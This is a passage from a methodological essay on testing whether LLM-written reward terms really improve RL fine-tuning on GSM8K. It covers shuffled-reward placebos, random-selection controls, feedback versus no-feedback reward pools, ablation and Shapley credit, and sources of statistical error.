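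The shuffle should allow a response to get its own score back. Forbidding this would make the real and shuffled scores negatively correlated, averaging −1/3 in a group of four, because a response with a high score could receive only the others' scores. With several added rewards, the designer should sum them first and then shuffle the totals. Shuffling each reward separately would break the correlations between them, so five similar rewards would dilute the base reward less than the real set does.

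Shuffling also changes the variance of the total reward. In the worked group, the real counter happens to give higher scores to wrong answers, which reduces the variance to 2.55, compared with an average of 4.80 under shuffling. A reward that gives higher scores to right answers would increase the variance instead. Another difference appears later in training. The real counter's scores stop varying once the policy has learned to write three lines, but under shuffling nothing rewards the extra lines, so the scores may keep varying and disturb training for longer.

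Noise of matched variance can deal with this second problem. The designer records the real term's average variance within groups at each step of the real run, then draws noise with the same variance at the corresponding step of the placebo run. The disturbance then fades as it did in the real run, but the noise doesn't reproduce ties between scores, so it still creates differences in a group where the real counter would give everyone 3 points. A designer who can run only one placebo should shuffle. If the spread of the shuffled scores differs greatly from that of the real scores, a run with matched noise is worth adding.

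### Placebos beside a correctness reward

Shao and colleagues and Mao and colleagues used only random rewards in their experiments. Adding a placebo term to working base rewards is different, because the base rewards still favor right answers in most groups with both right and wrong answers. The random term determines which answers are favored mainly where the base rewards tie.

Wang tested this combination directly by adding random noise to the task reward, with the same variance as the prediction reward. The household agent trained this way had a success rate of 23.4%. Training on the task reward alone gave 49.5% with the same seed, and 39.1% and 51.6% with two others. The noise run used only one seed, but its success rate was well below all three. Noise would probably do less harm in the GSM8K study, where the base rewards tie less often and the software doesn't pool rewards over many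 steps.

Random updates can also undo gains from correct rewards. Mao and colleagues trained five runs from another OLMo-2 checkpoint with correct rewards for 50 steps and coin-flip rewards for the remaining 450. One run had reached 90.5% by step 100 but ended at 3.0%. Another fell from 78.5% to 1.0%. Keeping a base reward on throughout training should repair some of this damage, though nobody has measured how much. Chen and colleagues suggest that mixing true and random rewards might encourage useful exploration, but they didn't test this.

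Most of this evidence makes a large placebo effect unlikely in the GSM8K study. The study trained a Llama model, and Llama models have mostly gained little or lost accuracy under random rewards. Most of the study's 50 single rewards also left the score close to that of base-only training. A large placebo effect is still possible, because the base-only policy scored far below the starting model's published result, and a lucky series of random updates might improve a policy that uses so little of its ability.

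Ahmadi and colleagues could settle this by repeating the run with the best five rewards and shuffling their total within each group. Three seeds would take under two and a half hours, at about 48 minutes per run. Scores near 44% would mean that almost all of the 22-point gain came from the content of the rewards, while scores near 60% would mean that most of it did not. One seed would not be enough, because among the 32 OLMo runs with random tokens and the instruction, one in eight gained more than 10 points by luck and one in four ended at 5% or less.

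## The random-selection control

A placebo tests whether the content of the added rewards matters. Even if it does, ranking the rewards may have been unnecessary, because other rewards from the same pool might have worked as well. The random-selection control tests this by training with k rewards drawn at random from the pool, where k is the size of the selected set. If R_k is the sum of k randomly drawn rewards, the effect of adding the selected set S splits into two parts:

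$$\Delta = \big(\mathbb{E}[F(\mathrm{train}(B+S))] - \mathbb{E}[F(\mathrm{train}(B+R_k))]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[F(\mathrm{train}(B+R_k))] - \mathbb{E}[F(\mathrm{train}(B))]\big)$$

The first bracket is the gain from selection, and the second is the effect of adding an unselected set. The average for R_k is over random draws as well as seeds, so estimating it takes many draws.

Cancer research provides a precedent. A gene signature is a set of genes whose activity is meant to predict how a patient's disease will progress. Researchers often treated a significant prediction as evidence that the biology behind their signature mattered. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) compared 47 published signatures with random sets of the same number of genes. Of the 47, 28 did not predict outcomes significantly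 better than random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significant predictors. The activity of many genes follows how fast cells divide, so almost any large set picks up that signal. Similarly, if most of the rewards that one language model writes for a task encourage the policy to write out its working, most sets drawn from that pool may help.

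### Running the control

1. Fix k and the selected set before training. The GSM8K study tried seven combinations, and comparing the best of seven with single random draws would favour the selected set.
2. Draw n sets of k rewards from the whole pool, including the selected rewards. In a pool of 50, about 42% of random fives contain at least one of the top five. Leaving the top five out would compare the selected set with the rejects and exaggerate the value of the ranking.
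3. Train with every set in the same way, from the same starting model and for the same number of steps. Use a new seed each time, since each score also includes seed noise.
4. Count m, the number of random sets that score as well as the selected set or better.

Suppose the ranking carries no information. The selected set is then just one more random draw, equally likely to finish in any position among the n + 1 sets. The probability that it finishes at least as high as it did is

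$$p = \frac{m + 1}{n + 1}$$

With one draw, p is 0.5 at best, because two equally good sets are equally likely to come first. Reaching p = 0.05 requires at least 19 draws, and with exactly 19 the selected set must beat them all. With 99 draws, p is still no higher than 0.05 if up to four match or beat the selected set. At about 48 minutes per run on the GSM8K study's hardware, 19 draws would take about 15 hours and 99 would take 79 hours, compared with 40 hours for the search.

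The p-value measures how unusual the selected set is, not how much selection helps. If a third of random sets matched the selected set and the rest made training fail, p would be about 0.33, but selection would still greatly improve the average result. Every draw's score is therefore worth publishing, along with the average and the share of draws that did worse than base-only training.

### The single draw in the GSM8K study

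Ahmadi and colleagues used only one random set, which reached 2.4% accuracy. Taken at face value, this result means that adding five randomly chosen rewards lowers accuracy by 41 points compared with base-only training, and that selecting the rewards raises it by 64 points compared with the random set.

The five randomly selected rewards included the failed reward `efficiency_vs_accuracy`, which gives its highest score to correct answers reached in at most 30 words of reasoning. The policy trained with that reward alone gave 1,270 wrong answers, almost as many as the 1,277 from the policy trained with all five. The control therefore mostly repeated a result from the screening runs and provides little information about the other four rewards. The authors call the failed reward the main cause of the collapse.

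Most random sets would not contain a failed reward. Three of the 50 rewards failed badly, so the probability that a random five contains at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{47}{5} \Big/ \binom{50}{5} = 1 - \frac{1{,}533{,}939}{2{,}118{,}760} = 0.276$$

The probability of drawing `efficiency_vs_accuracy` is 5/50, or 10%. The published result is therefore a poor guide to the 72% of draws that contain no failed reward.

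The pool also contained six rewards that each gave an F1 above 0.75 when added alone. Counting the possible sets in the same way gives three groups:

| Contents of a random five | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| At least one of the three failed rewards | 27.6% |
| No failed reward, at least one of the top six | 37.0% |
| No failed reward and none of the top six | 35.4% |

If one strong reward is enough to lift a whole set, 37% of random draws might do about as well as the ranked sets, and p would be far above 0.05. The study gives a hint that a set can include weaker rewards and still do well. Its "best five" set took one reward from each round, but the five top-ranked rewards all came from rounds 2, 4 and 5. At least two of the "best five" therefore ranked sixth or lower, yet that set did as well as the top five. But four useless rewards might dilute a strong one until it has little effect.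 Nineteen draws would probably include about seven sets with a strong reward and no failed one, enough to see whether the strong reward lifts the set or is diluted.

### The screening runs as a random-1 control

The study already contains a full set of draws for k = 1, since each of the 50 screening runs added one reward to the base. The round means of 0.596 to 0.632 are close to the base-only F1 of 0.609, so adding one generated reward barely changed F1 on average.

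That average includes a few large effects in both directions. Without the three failures, the other 47 rewards have a mean F1 of about 0.645, and removing the top six as well leaves 41 with a mean of about 0.63. These figures are approximate because the authors don't give the mean for round 2. An ordinary reward from this pool therefore raised F1 by perhaps 0.02, no more than the difference between the highest and lowest of the three runs with the best five.

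These 50 runs can't provide a p-value for the line counter, because the authors chose it for having the highest of the 50 scores. Some reward would have come first even if all 50 were equally good. A fair test would train with the line counter again under a new seed and compare the result with new runs of 19 randomly chosen single rewards.

### Ranking, filtering and feedback

Ahmadi and colleagues conclude from the random five that the "ranked-feedback loop" produced the gain. The loop does two things. It ranks the finished rewards, so that the designer can choose among them, and it sends the ranking back to Kimi K2, which may improve the next batch. Testing these effects requires different draws:

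| Question | What to draw | Time on the study's hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Does ranking beat chance? | Sets of five from all 50 rewards | 15 hours for 19 draws |
| Does ranking beat chance once the failed rewards are gone? | Sets of five from the other 47 | 15 hours for 19 draws |
| Does feedback beat writing the same number of rewards without it? | A new pool of 50 written without feedback | 40 hours per pool, plus final training |

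To see why removing the failures matters, suppose random sets without a failed reward average 50% accuracy and sets with one score 2.4%. Random sets then average 36.9% overall, and the best five beat that by 29 points. About 13 of those points come from avoiding failures, and the other 16 come from choosing well among rewards that work. A crude filter might be enough to gain the 13 points. The three failures scored between 3% and 9%, so a much shorter screening run might have identified them. The designer should set the rule for removing failures before drawing any sets. The rule could be to drop any reward whose screening accuracy is less than half the base-only figure.

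The same runs can help answer both of the first two questions. Of the sets drawn at random from all 50 rewards, 72.4% contain no failed rewards and 27.6% contain at least one. A designer could train with 19 sets from the 47 working rewards and a few sets that include a failure, then weight the two averages by those percentages.

Drawing more random sets from the existing pool cannot show whether feedback helped. Kimi K2 wrote 40 of the 50 rewards in the pool after seeing earlier results, and both the random five and the ranked sets came from this pool, so any benefit from feedback is present in both.

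The three best rewards came from the last two rounds, which is weak evidence that later rounds produced better rewards. If the round made no difference, this would happen with probability 1,140/19,600, or 5.8%, and even that makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the authors noticed the pattern afterwards. None of the top five came from the first round, the only one without feedback, but that would happen 31% of the time by chance. Two of the top five came from round 2, when Kimi K2 had seen the results of only ten rewards.

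In later rounds, the prompt also listed the names and descriptions of all the accepted rewards, with instructions for Kimi K2 to avoid duplicating them and to cover new aspects of mathematical reasoning. These additions could have led to better rewards even without any scores.

### Best-of-three selection

Wang and colleagues compared revising a reward with simply choosing among several first attempts. In their best-of-three control, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote three functions independently, and each trained a policy for 500 episodes. The best function then trained a new policy for 3,000 episodes, so the total matched the maximum budget for revision. The table shows success rates on three grid puzzles, averaged over ten seeds except for one cell with nine:

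| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One first attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| Best of three first attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% | 24.3% |
| Revision using scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Revision using scores and a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% | not tested |
| Revision with the list and an automatic diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% | 24.3% |

Selection alone can account for most of the gain on DoorKey-8×8. The wide spread between seeds suggests that most reward functions either worked very well or failed almost completely. If each one works with probability 0.583, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.417³, or 92.7%, almost exactly the observed 92.3%. The same calculation gives 67% for KeyCorridor, somewhat above the observed 60.1%. Full revision led best-of-three by 27 points on KeyCorridor, but the 95% interval runs from −3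 to 55.

Revision using only scores did worse than best-of-three on all three puzzles, and worse than a single first attempt on two. This form of revision is the closest to the GSM8K search, in which Kimi K2 received a list of names, rounds, F1 scores and accuracies. The comparison is imperfect, because Kimi K2 saw scores for the whole pool while Haiku saw the results of one function at a time. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a list of scores is enough to improve the next reward.

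The list of common mistakes helped much more, but a designer can put that list in the first prompt, before there is any feedback. When Wang and colleagues included both the list and a full description of the puzzle in the first prompt, Haiku's first attempts reached 79.2% on DoorKey-8×8 and 52.1% on KeyCorridor. By the calculation above, the best of three such attempts would reach about 99% and 89%, which would match or slightly beat full revision in the table, but nobody has run that comparison.

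A small population search used the fuller prompt. Haiku wrote two functions, the system picked the better one after short training runs, and Haiku wrote two revisions of that function using its scores. The best function then received the full training run. The number of calls to Haiku and the total number of episodes matched the maximum for revision with a diagnosis. The population search scored 98.4% against 94.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% against 46.5% on KeyCorridor. Neither difference was significant (p = 0.15 and 0.34). Because the search uses both selection and scores, it can't separate their effects, but it gives no sign that the diagnosis was worth adding.

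Selection should work best when candidates differ more from each other than repeated runs of the same candidate do. To measure this, Wang and colleagues trained with five reward functions, using the same five seeds for each. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation on DoorKey-8×8 but only 7% on the simulated one-legged hopper, with wide intervals around both estimates. On the hopper, picking the best of three functions after one short run each would mostly mean picking the one with the luckiest run.

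### Equal numbers of candidates with and without feedback

The Eureka team made an early comparison of this kind in 2023. They had the language model write 32 rewards at once without feedback, as many as Eureka usually writes in two rounds. The two rounds with feedback did better on both benchmark suites, and the team concluded that writing more first attempts could not replace revision.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* repeats the comparison on ten robot-arm tasks with more candidates. Each search generated 80 rewards, split into anywhere from 80 rounds of one to a single round of 80 with no feedback. After the first 16 rewards, the split made little difference on seven tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst, so feedback apparently helped.

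With all 80 rewards, that advantage was no longer visible. The single round scored 1 percentage point higher than five rounds of 16 across the ten tasks, with a 95% interval of about 0 to 2. On the three hardest tasks it scored 4 points higher, with an interval of −2 to 10. Five rounds of 16 were the weakest of the equal-sized arrangements, so this comparison favors the single round. Even so, writing many more first attempts seems to have largely made up for the lack of feedback. The researchers suggest that later rounds add little because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and revisions mainly adjust the weights.

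The two sets of results may differ because they came from different language models. Eureka used GPT-4, while the benchmark used Claude Opus 5, whose first attempts may be good enough to need less feedback. This is a guess, because the benchmark didn't vary the model.

The researchers also tested 30 design choices, turning each one on in the search methods where it applied. They used nine tasks and five seeds. Only four choices clearly helped:

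- showing the language model a history of four turns
- summarising the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward during training

The first two change the feedback itself, so its form seems to matter. But feedback on each reward component, a central feature of Eureka, showed no clear benefit. Neither did keeping 16 surviving rewards instead of one, or always revising the best reward found so far. With 30 separate 95% intervals, chance alone would produce about one apparent benefit, so one of the four may not be real.

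### Evidence from searches for algorithms

Language models also search for algorithms by writing programs and receiving their scores, and researchers have compared this with plain sampling. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that in every setting, at least one simple baseline matched or beat a purpose-built evolution system under the same budget. One baseline samples programs independently, with no feedback. Another samples them in sequence, conditioning each on earlier ones, so the result is stronger evidence against the need for elaborate search methods than against the value of feedback. Comparing the evolution system with the best of several baselines also slightly favors the baselines.

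*Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) shows how much the prompt matters in such comparisons. The task was to write fast programs for least squares, the standard method of fitting an equation to data by minimising squared errors. Each search produced 200 programs. When the language models received the same starting program and performance measures as in the evolutionary search, random sampling improved substantially on that program. With a more basic starting program and less context, random sampling never improved on its starting point. A designer who gave the no-feedback pool a poorer prompt could therefore mistake the effect of the prompt for the effect of feedback.

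### Evidence that feedback matters

Feedback made a much larger difference in *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), where a language model wrote rewards to make simulated robots move in a particular style, such as crawling sideways like a crab. The system keeps a record of earlier rewards, the behaviour each one produced, and the lessons drawn from it. Without access to this record, average accuracy on three tasks fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, even though the language model still received comments on video of the latest policy. The fall was large on every task, but its exact size is uncertain because the published spread covers repeated tests of one selected policy and doesn't include variation between searches.

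The benefit also appears to depend on the task. Li and colleagues tested seven cut-down versions of their search agent, including some with restricted access to past results and one that started afresh every round. On average, these versions lost 6% of the full system's gain in traffic-signal control, 19% in walking robots, 35% in robotic manipulation and 58% in running a power grid. The policy gets frequent feedback during training in traffic control and very little in the power grid. The researchers did not test a pool of reward functions written without feedback, so these figures measure how much of the gain is lost when the search is restricted.

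Human comments may also help more than scores. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) searched for rewards that train a driver in a racing game. In each round, the system wrote ten rewards, trained with five, picked the best driver and passed a person's comments on it to the language model. In ten searches, all ten final drivers kept within limits on collisions and time off the track. Eight of ten did when the system wrote only one reward per round, which left nothing to select from, and three of ten did when a language model wrote the comments instead of a person. A gap as large as ten to three would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time, but the gap between ten and eight could easily be luck.

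The racing study also tested one of its selection rules against chance. To choose which five of the ten rewards to train with, the system checked how well each agreed with preferences collected in earlier rounds. The researchers found that this rule predicted results clearly better than chance only after about 100 preferences, but each search collected at most 40. They concluded that the rule had probably contributed little. Choosing the five at random might have worked as well, without the need to check agreement.

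### A pool written without feedback

For the GSM8K study, the missing comparison would start with a new pool of 50 rewards. Kimi K2 would receive the same prompt as before, including the instructions and sample problems, but without the ranked results. The rewards would then go through the same automatic checks and 500-step screening runs.

The list of earlier names and descriptions should probably stay in the prompt. Without it, Kimi K2 might write many versions of the same reward, and the comparison would mix the effect of scores with the effect of avoiding duplicates. Another option is a placebo that keeps the ranked summary but shuffles the scores among the rewards, so that the prompt has the same length and format but no information about which rewards worked.

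The final measure should be the accuracy of a policy trained with the top five rewards from each pool, using new seeds. The average quality of the pool matters less because the designer discards most of the rewards. Feedback could raise the average by preventing failures without improving the top five.

One new pool would not be enough, because a whole search can do well by chance. Comparing one pool with feedback to one without gives p = 0.5 at best, for the same reason that one random draw does. With three pools of each kind, there are 20 ways to label three of the six as having feedback, so if all three pools with feedback beat all three without it, p is 1/20, or 0.05. The study already has one pool with feedback, so this would take five more searches, or about 200 hours on a single graphics card, plus the final training runs.

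## Crediting a gain to single reward terms

A designer who knows that a set of added rewards helps may also want to know which of them caused the gain. The designer could then remove useless terms and, if one term produced the whole gain, check it more closely for loopholes. The usual method is ablation, which means retraining with parts of the reward switched on or off.

### Three kinds of ablation

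Write v(A) for the expected test score after training with the base rewards plus the added rewards in A, so that v(∅) is the base-only score. Let M be the full set. Two simple ablations give reward i the credit

$$\text{add-one: } v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing) \qquad\qquad \text{leave-one-out: } v(M) - v(M \setminus \{i\})$$

Add-one measures a reward's effect when it is the only one added, and leave-one-out measures what is lost when only that reward is removed. A full factorial design trains with every combination of the k rewards, which takes 2^k runs.

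All three methods give the same result if each reward adds the same number of points regardless of which others are present, but their results differ when rewards interact. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide to experiments in computing, warns that changing one factor at a time cannot find a benefit that appears only when two factors are combined.

Some researchers add the terms one after another and credit each with the change it brings. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) did this with seven versions of a reward for a currency-trading agent. Results got worse from the first version to the second, recovered, dipped at the sixth and were best at the seventh. The same terms could have received different credit if they had been added in a different order.

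### A two-by-two example

Wang and colleagues trained agents on the key-and-door puzzle DoorKey-8×8 with and without a generated reward, and with and without RND, the bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The environment's own reward was on in every run. These are the success rates from their main comparison and an appendix:

| | No novelty bonus | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No generated reward | 2.3% | 0.1% |
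| Generated reward | 58.3% | 0.1% |

Add-one measures the effect of adding a term to the base reward alone, and leave-one-out measures the effect of removing it from the full reward, so the two can give different values and both be correct. Add-one credits the generated reward with 58.3 − 2.3 = +56.0 points. Leave-one-out credits it with 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, because the novelty bonus ruins training with or without the generated reward. The novelty bonus lowers the score by 2.2 points under add-one and by 58.2 under leave-one-out.

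The interaction is the part of the combined result that the two add-one effects fail to predict:

$$0.1 - 58.3 - 0.1 + 2.3 = -56.0$$

Here it cancels the whole benefit of the generated reward. The asymmetry is partly due to the scale, since an agent's success rate of 2.3% can drop by at most 2.3 percentage points.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is a rule for dividing up such a total. Add the rewards one at a time in some order, note how much the score changes when reward i arrives, and average that change over all k! orders:

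$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{k!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\, v(\text{earlier rewards and } i) - v(\text{earlier rewards}) \,\big]$$

Two rewards can be added in two orders, and each reward's share is its average effect over both. The generated reward adds 56.0 points if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its share is +28.0. The novelty bonus lowers the score by 2.2 points if it is added first and by 58.2 if it is added second, so its share is −30.2. The shares sum to −2.2, the total change from 2.3% to 0.1%. Each share also equals the reward's add-one effect plus half the interaction.

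Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, recommend the Shapley value for dividing an investment return among the decisions behind it. They note that it is the only rule with four properties: the shares and the baseline add up to the result, the baseline is the result with every part off, interchangeable parts get equal shares, and a part's share never falls when its contributions rise.

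### What a share does and does not mean

Adding the generated reward brought 56 points without the novelty bonus and nothing with it. Its share of +28.0 is the average of these two gains, so it doesn't describe either case. A designer deciding which terms to keep should look at the four cells in the table, where the generated reward alone is the best choice.

The share of a gain credited to one reward term also depends on which other terms are included and on the settings used. The novelty bonus had an untuned coefficient of 0.1. With the 0.01 that worked on the smaller puzzle, the combination might have kept much of the 58.3%, but nobody has reported that run.

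These estimates are imprecise because the generated reward's success rate had a standard deviation of 47.3 points across its ten seeds. The interaction therefore has a 95% interval of roughly −90 to −22 points. Half of this uncertainty carries over to the shares, about 17 points either way.

The credit a reward term gets also depends on how the model is tested. In *Effects of Structural Reward Shaping on Biophysical Properties in RL-Trained Plasmid Generators*, Thiel, Cunningham and Barnes (2026) used GRPO to train a model that writes plasmids, the small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes. With the full reward, 66.9% of its designs passed a quality check. Removing a bonus for putting the parts of a gene in the right order cut this to 19.8%. Removing a penalty for repeated sequences or a preference for certain lengths raised it to 72.2% and 71.4%, though the designs became less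 varied. When the researchers sampled from the same trained models at a higher temperature, both terms raised the pass rate, which was 78.3% with the full reward, 75.2% without the repetition penalty and 72.2% without the length preference.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) zeroed each of five tool-use rewards in turn. Removing the reward for correct arguments lowered the score on one benchmark by 4.2 points and raised it on another. Because the result can depend on the benchmark, a designer should choose the benchmark before running the ablation.

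### Redundant rewards

Suppose either of two rewards is enough to produce a gain of 1, and having both adds nothing. Add-one credits each reward with 1, for a total of 2, and leave-one-out credits each with 0. Moehle and colleagues use this example to show that add-one gives too much credit and leave-one-out too little. The Shapley shares are one half each.

Similarly, in the GSM8K study, Ahmadi and colleagues added each of the five best rewards alone. Converted to accuracy, the gains over base-only training were 21.1, 20.9, 20.5, 20.0 and 16.7 points. If those gains added up, the five rewards together would reach 143% accuracy. Together they reached 65.1%, a gain of 21.3 points, and the top ten did no better.

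Flexible parsing makes the overlap clearer still:

| Rewards added to the base | Strict accuracy | Flexible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Line counter alone | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Top three | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| Top five | 65.1% | 67.2% |

With flexible parsing, the runs with one, three and five rewards score within a point of each other. The top-three run may have lost marks for formatting because all three rewards score only the reasoning, and together they diluted the base rewards for correct tags. The two rewards added in the top-five run also score the answer, and `step_by_step_accuracy` returns −1 when the answer tags are missing. That would explain why formatting recovered, but each row is a single run, so the recovery could also be chance.

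The study has no leave-one-out runs. If the top five rewards are interchangeable, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, and a designer who concluded that each was useless might remove all five and lose 21 points. Each reward's Shapley share would be about 4 points, which could also mislead, because any one of them could produce the whole gain on its own.

Comparing leave-one-out with Shapley estimates helps in assigning credit. *ModelLens* (2026), which presents a system for predicting which AI model suits a task, found that a model's name and description each helped a lot alone, but either one added little once the other was included. Shapley estimates showed this overlap, but leave-one-out did not.

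Two rewards can produce redundant gains without measuring the same thing. A line counter and a check for arithmetic could encourage different habits and still reach the same limit, set by the model's ability or by 500 steps of training. Correlating their scores within groups of answers would help distinguish these cases. A high correlation suggests shared content. If the scores are nearly independent and the gains are still not additive, a common limit is more likely, and longer training or harder questions might separate the rewards. Rewards can also be redundant on one measure but not another. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), a reward for correct parts and a reward for correct structure gave similar accuracy on the parts, but using both produced the highest number of fully correct answers.

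### The number of runs

The table shows how many training runs each design needs, with one seed per run. The hours are based on 48 minutes per run, as on the GSM8K study's hardware.

| Design | 5 rewards | 10 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Add-one or leave-one-out | 6 runs (5 hours) | 11 runs (9 hours) |
| Fraction that separates single effects from pairwise interactions | 16 runs (13 hours) | 32 runs (26 hours) |
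| Fraction that also separates the pairwise interactions from each other | 16 runs (13 hours) | 128 runs (102 hours) |
| Every combination | 32 runs (26 hours) | 1,024 runs (819 hours) |

A fractional factorial design trains with only a chosen subset of the reward combinations, so some effects become impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) describes the smallest case, three factors in four runs, where each single effect is mixed up with the interaction of the other two. With rewards A, B and C, the four runs could be A alone, B alone, C alone and all three. If B and C work only as a pair and A does nothing, only the run with all three succeeds. Reward A was on in that run and off in two of the failures, so it appears to help even though it has no effect.

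Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations avoids confusing the effect of a single term with a pairwise interaction. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding agent this way, in eight runs instead of 16. For five rewards, a suitable half of the 32 combinations is the 16 with an odd number of rewards switched on. These are each reward alone, every set of three, and all five together.

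If the rewards are redundant, so that any one is enough for the full gain, all 16 runs with an odd number of rewards switched on succeed equally and the analysis gives no reward any credit. The half with an even number switched on suits the GSM8K study better because it includes the base-only run and all five leave-one-out runs. But with only five rewards, there is little reason to run only half the combinations. Ahmadi and colleagues already have eight of the 32 combinations of their top five: the base alone, the five single rewards, the top three and the top five. The other 24 would take about 19 hours, less than half as long as the search.

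A full factorial also makes better use of each run. When the authors repeated their best five, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across seeds. With that much variation, a leave-one-out effect estimated from two single runs has a standard error of 2.4 points. The full factorial estimates a reward's average effect by comparing 16 runs with it to 16 without it, which reduces the standard error to 0.6 points.

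The noise can be far larger. Wang and colleagues removed the automatic warnings in their reward-revision system one at a time, using three seeds. Without the warning about stalled learning, success on the KeyCorridor puzzle fell from 71% to 18%. But that warning needed more than 1,000 trial episodes to trigger, and the trials lasted only 500, so removing it could not have had any effect. The 53-point drop came from random variation between runs.

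For ten rewards, sampling is more practical than running every combination. The designer draws a few random orders, adds the rewards one by one in each, and averages the change from each reward across the orders. Ten orders need at most 92 runs, or about 74 hours, since all of them share the base-only run and the full set. The estimated shares sum to the total change because the changes in each order do. In a test with ten features, Moehle and colleagues got smaller errors by sampling additions of one feature to a random set of the others than by sampling whole orders. Their test function had no noise, though, and two training runs with the same rewards can differ by several points.

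### Selecting rewards during training

A designer who wants a good set of reward terms, but doesn't need to know how much each term contributes, can avoid finishing most of the training runs. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice among candidate rewards as a bandit problem, like choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Its system keeps a separate policy for each candidate. It repeatedly picks one policy to train further, tests it on the task's own reward, and gradually gives more training time to the candidates that do well. On simulated robot tasks, it found rewards that performed 56% better on average than those from methods like Eureka with the same amount of training, and it needed up to eight times less computation to match rewards written by experts.

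ORSO chooses between whole reward functions. A designer could enter all 32 combinations of five rewards as candidates, but the scores would suit an ablation poorly. The losing combinations stop training early, so subtracting their scores from the winner's would mix the effect of a reward with the effect of more training steps. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) switches reward schemes while the same policies keep learning. There, the value of a scheme changes during training, so its result depends partly on the schemes used before it.

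### Separating content from weight

Going from one added reward to five gives the policy new information about its answers. It also increases the spread of the added part of the reward, which reduces the base reward's relative influence. Ahmadi and colleagues sum their rewards with equal coefficients, so their comparison of one, three, five and ten rewards doesn't separate the two effects.

Leave-one-out has a similar problem. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that GRPO's denominator depends on the variance of every reward and on the correlations between them. Removing one term therefore changes the influence of all the others.

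The remedy is to hold the variance of the added part fixed. If k rewards each have variance v within a group and every pair has correlation ρ, their sum has variance kv[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. Multiplying the sum by

$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k\,[1 + (k-1)\rho]}}$$

brings the variance back to v. For five rewards, c is 0.45 if they are independent, 0.26 if their correlations are 0.5, and 0.20 if they are identical. Real rewards won't share a single variance and correlation, so it is simpler to score a few hundred groups of answers from the starting model and measure the variance of each sum directly. The designer should then leave c alone during training. Updating it would amplify whatever differences remain after the policy has learned to satisfy a reward, when that reward would normally fade out.

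Terms can have unequal influence even when their total is matched. In an example from *CorrGRPO*, one of three rewards accounted for 91% of the variance of the sum, so the set was close to a single reward. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation before adding them fixes this, but the part that similar rewards share is still counted twice. Olaleye and colleagues address that problem. The match also fails in groups where the base rewards tie, because GRPO cancels the coefficient there.

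For the GSM8K study, two more runs would complete a two-by-two design with content on one side and weight on the other:

| | Spread of the line counter | Spread of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Line counter | 64.9% | not run |
| Top five | not run | 65.1% |

The two existing results are almost equal. The four extra rewards may have added nothing, or the extra dilution may have cancelled their benefit. If the top five, scaled down to the line counter's spread, reached 70%, the four extra rewards would be worth about 5 points at that weight, and the top five's original weight would be the problem. If the line counter, scaled up to the top five's spread, fell to 55%, the extra rewards would be worth about 10 points at the larger weight. Three seeds in each cell would take ten more runs, or about eight hours.

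## Training runs, test questions and reward draws as sources of error

Most results in the GSM8K study, including both controls, come from a single training run. Repeating the experiment would give a different score, and how different depends on what the researchers repeat. They could test the same policy on new questions, train with the same rewards under a new seed, or draw a new set of rewards. Each kind of variation limits a different claim:

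| Source of variation | Claim it limits |
|---|---|
| Test questions | This trained policy is better at such problems than that one |
| Training seeds | These rewards train better policies than those |
| Reward draws | Ranked rewards beat randomly chosen ones, or one search method beats another |

### Error from the test questions

Accuracy on 1,319 questions is an estimate of accuracy on all problems of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population. If each answer is either right or wrong, accuracy a on N questions has a standard error of

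$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

The study's best five rewards have an accuracy of 0.660, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The 95% interval is 63.4% to 68.6%, or 1.96 standard errors each way.

Ahmadi and colleagues used the bootstrap instead. They drew 1,319 questions from the test set with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all, and recalculated the accuracy. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 63.5% to 68.6%. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, and here the two methods agree almost exactly.

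The study's F1 is accuracy on a different scale, so the two intervals should match after conversion. The published F1 interval runs from 0.756 to 0.832, but converting the accuracy interval gives 0.777 to 0.814, which is half as wide. At least one of the published intervals must be wrong, and the formula above supports the one for accuracy.

Comparing two policies on the same questions is more precise than comparing two separate scores, because policies tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose policies A and B answer 100 questions:

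| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 50 | 14 |
| A wrong | 6 | 30 |

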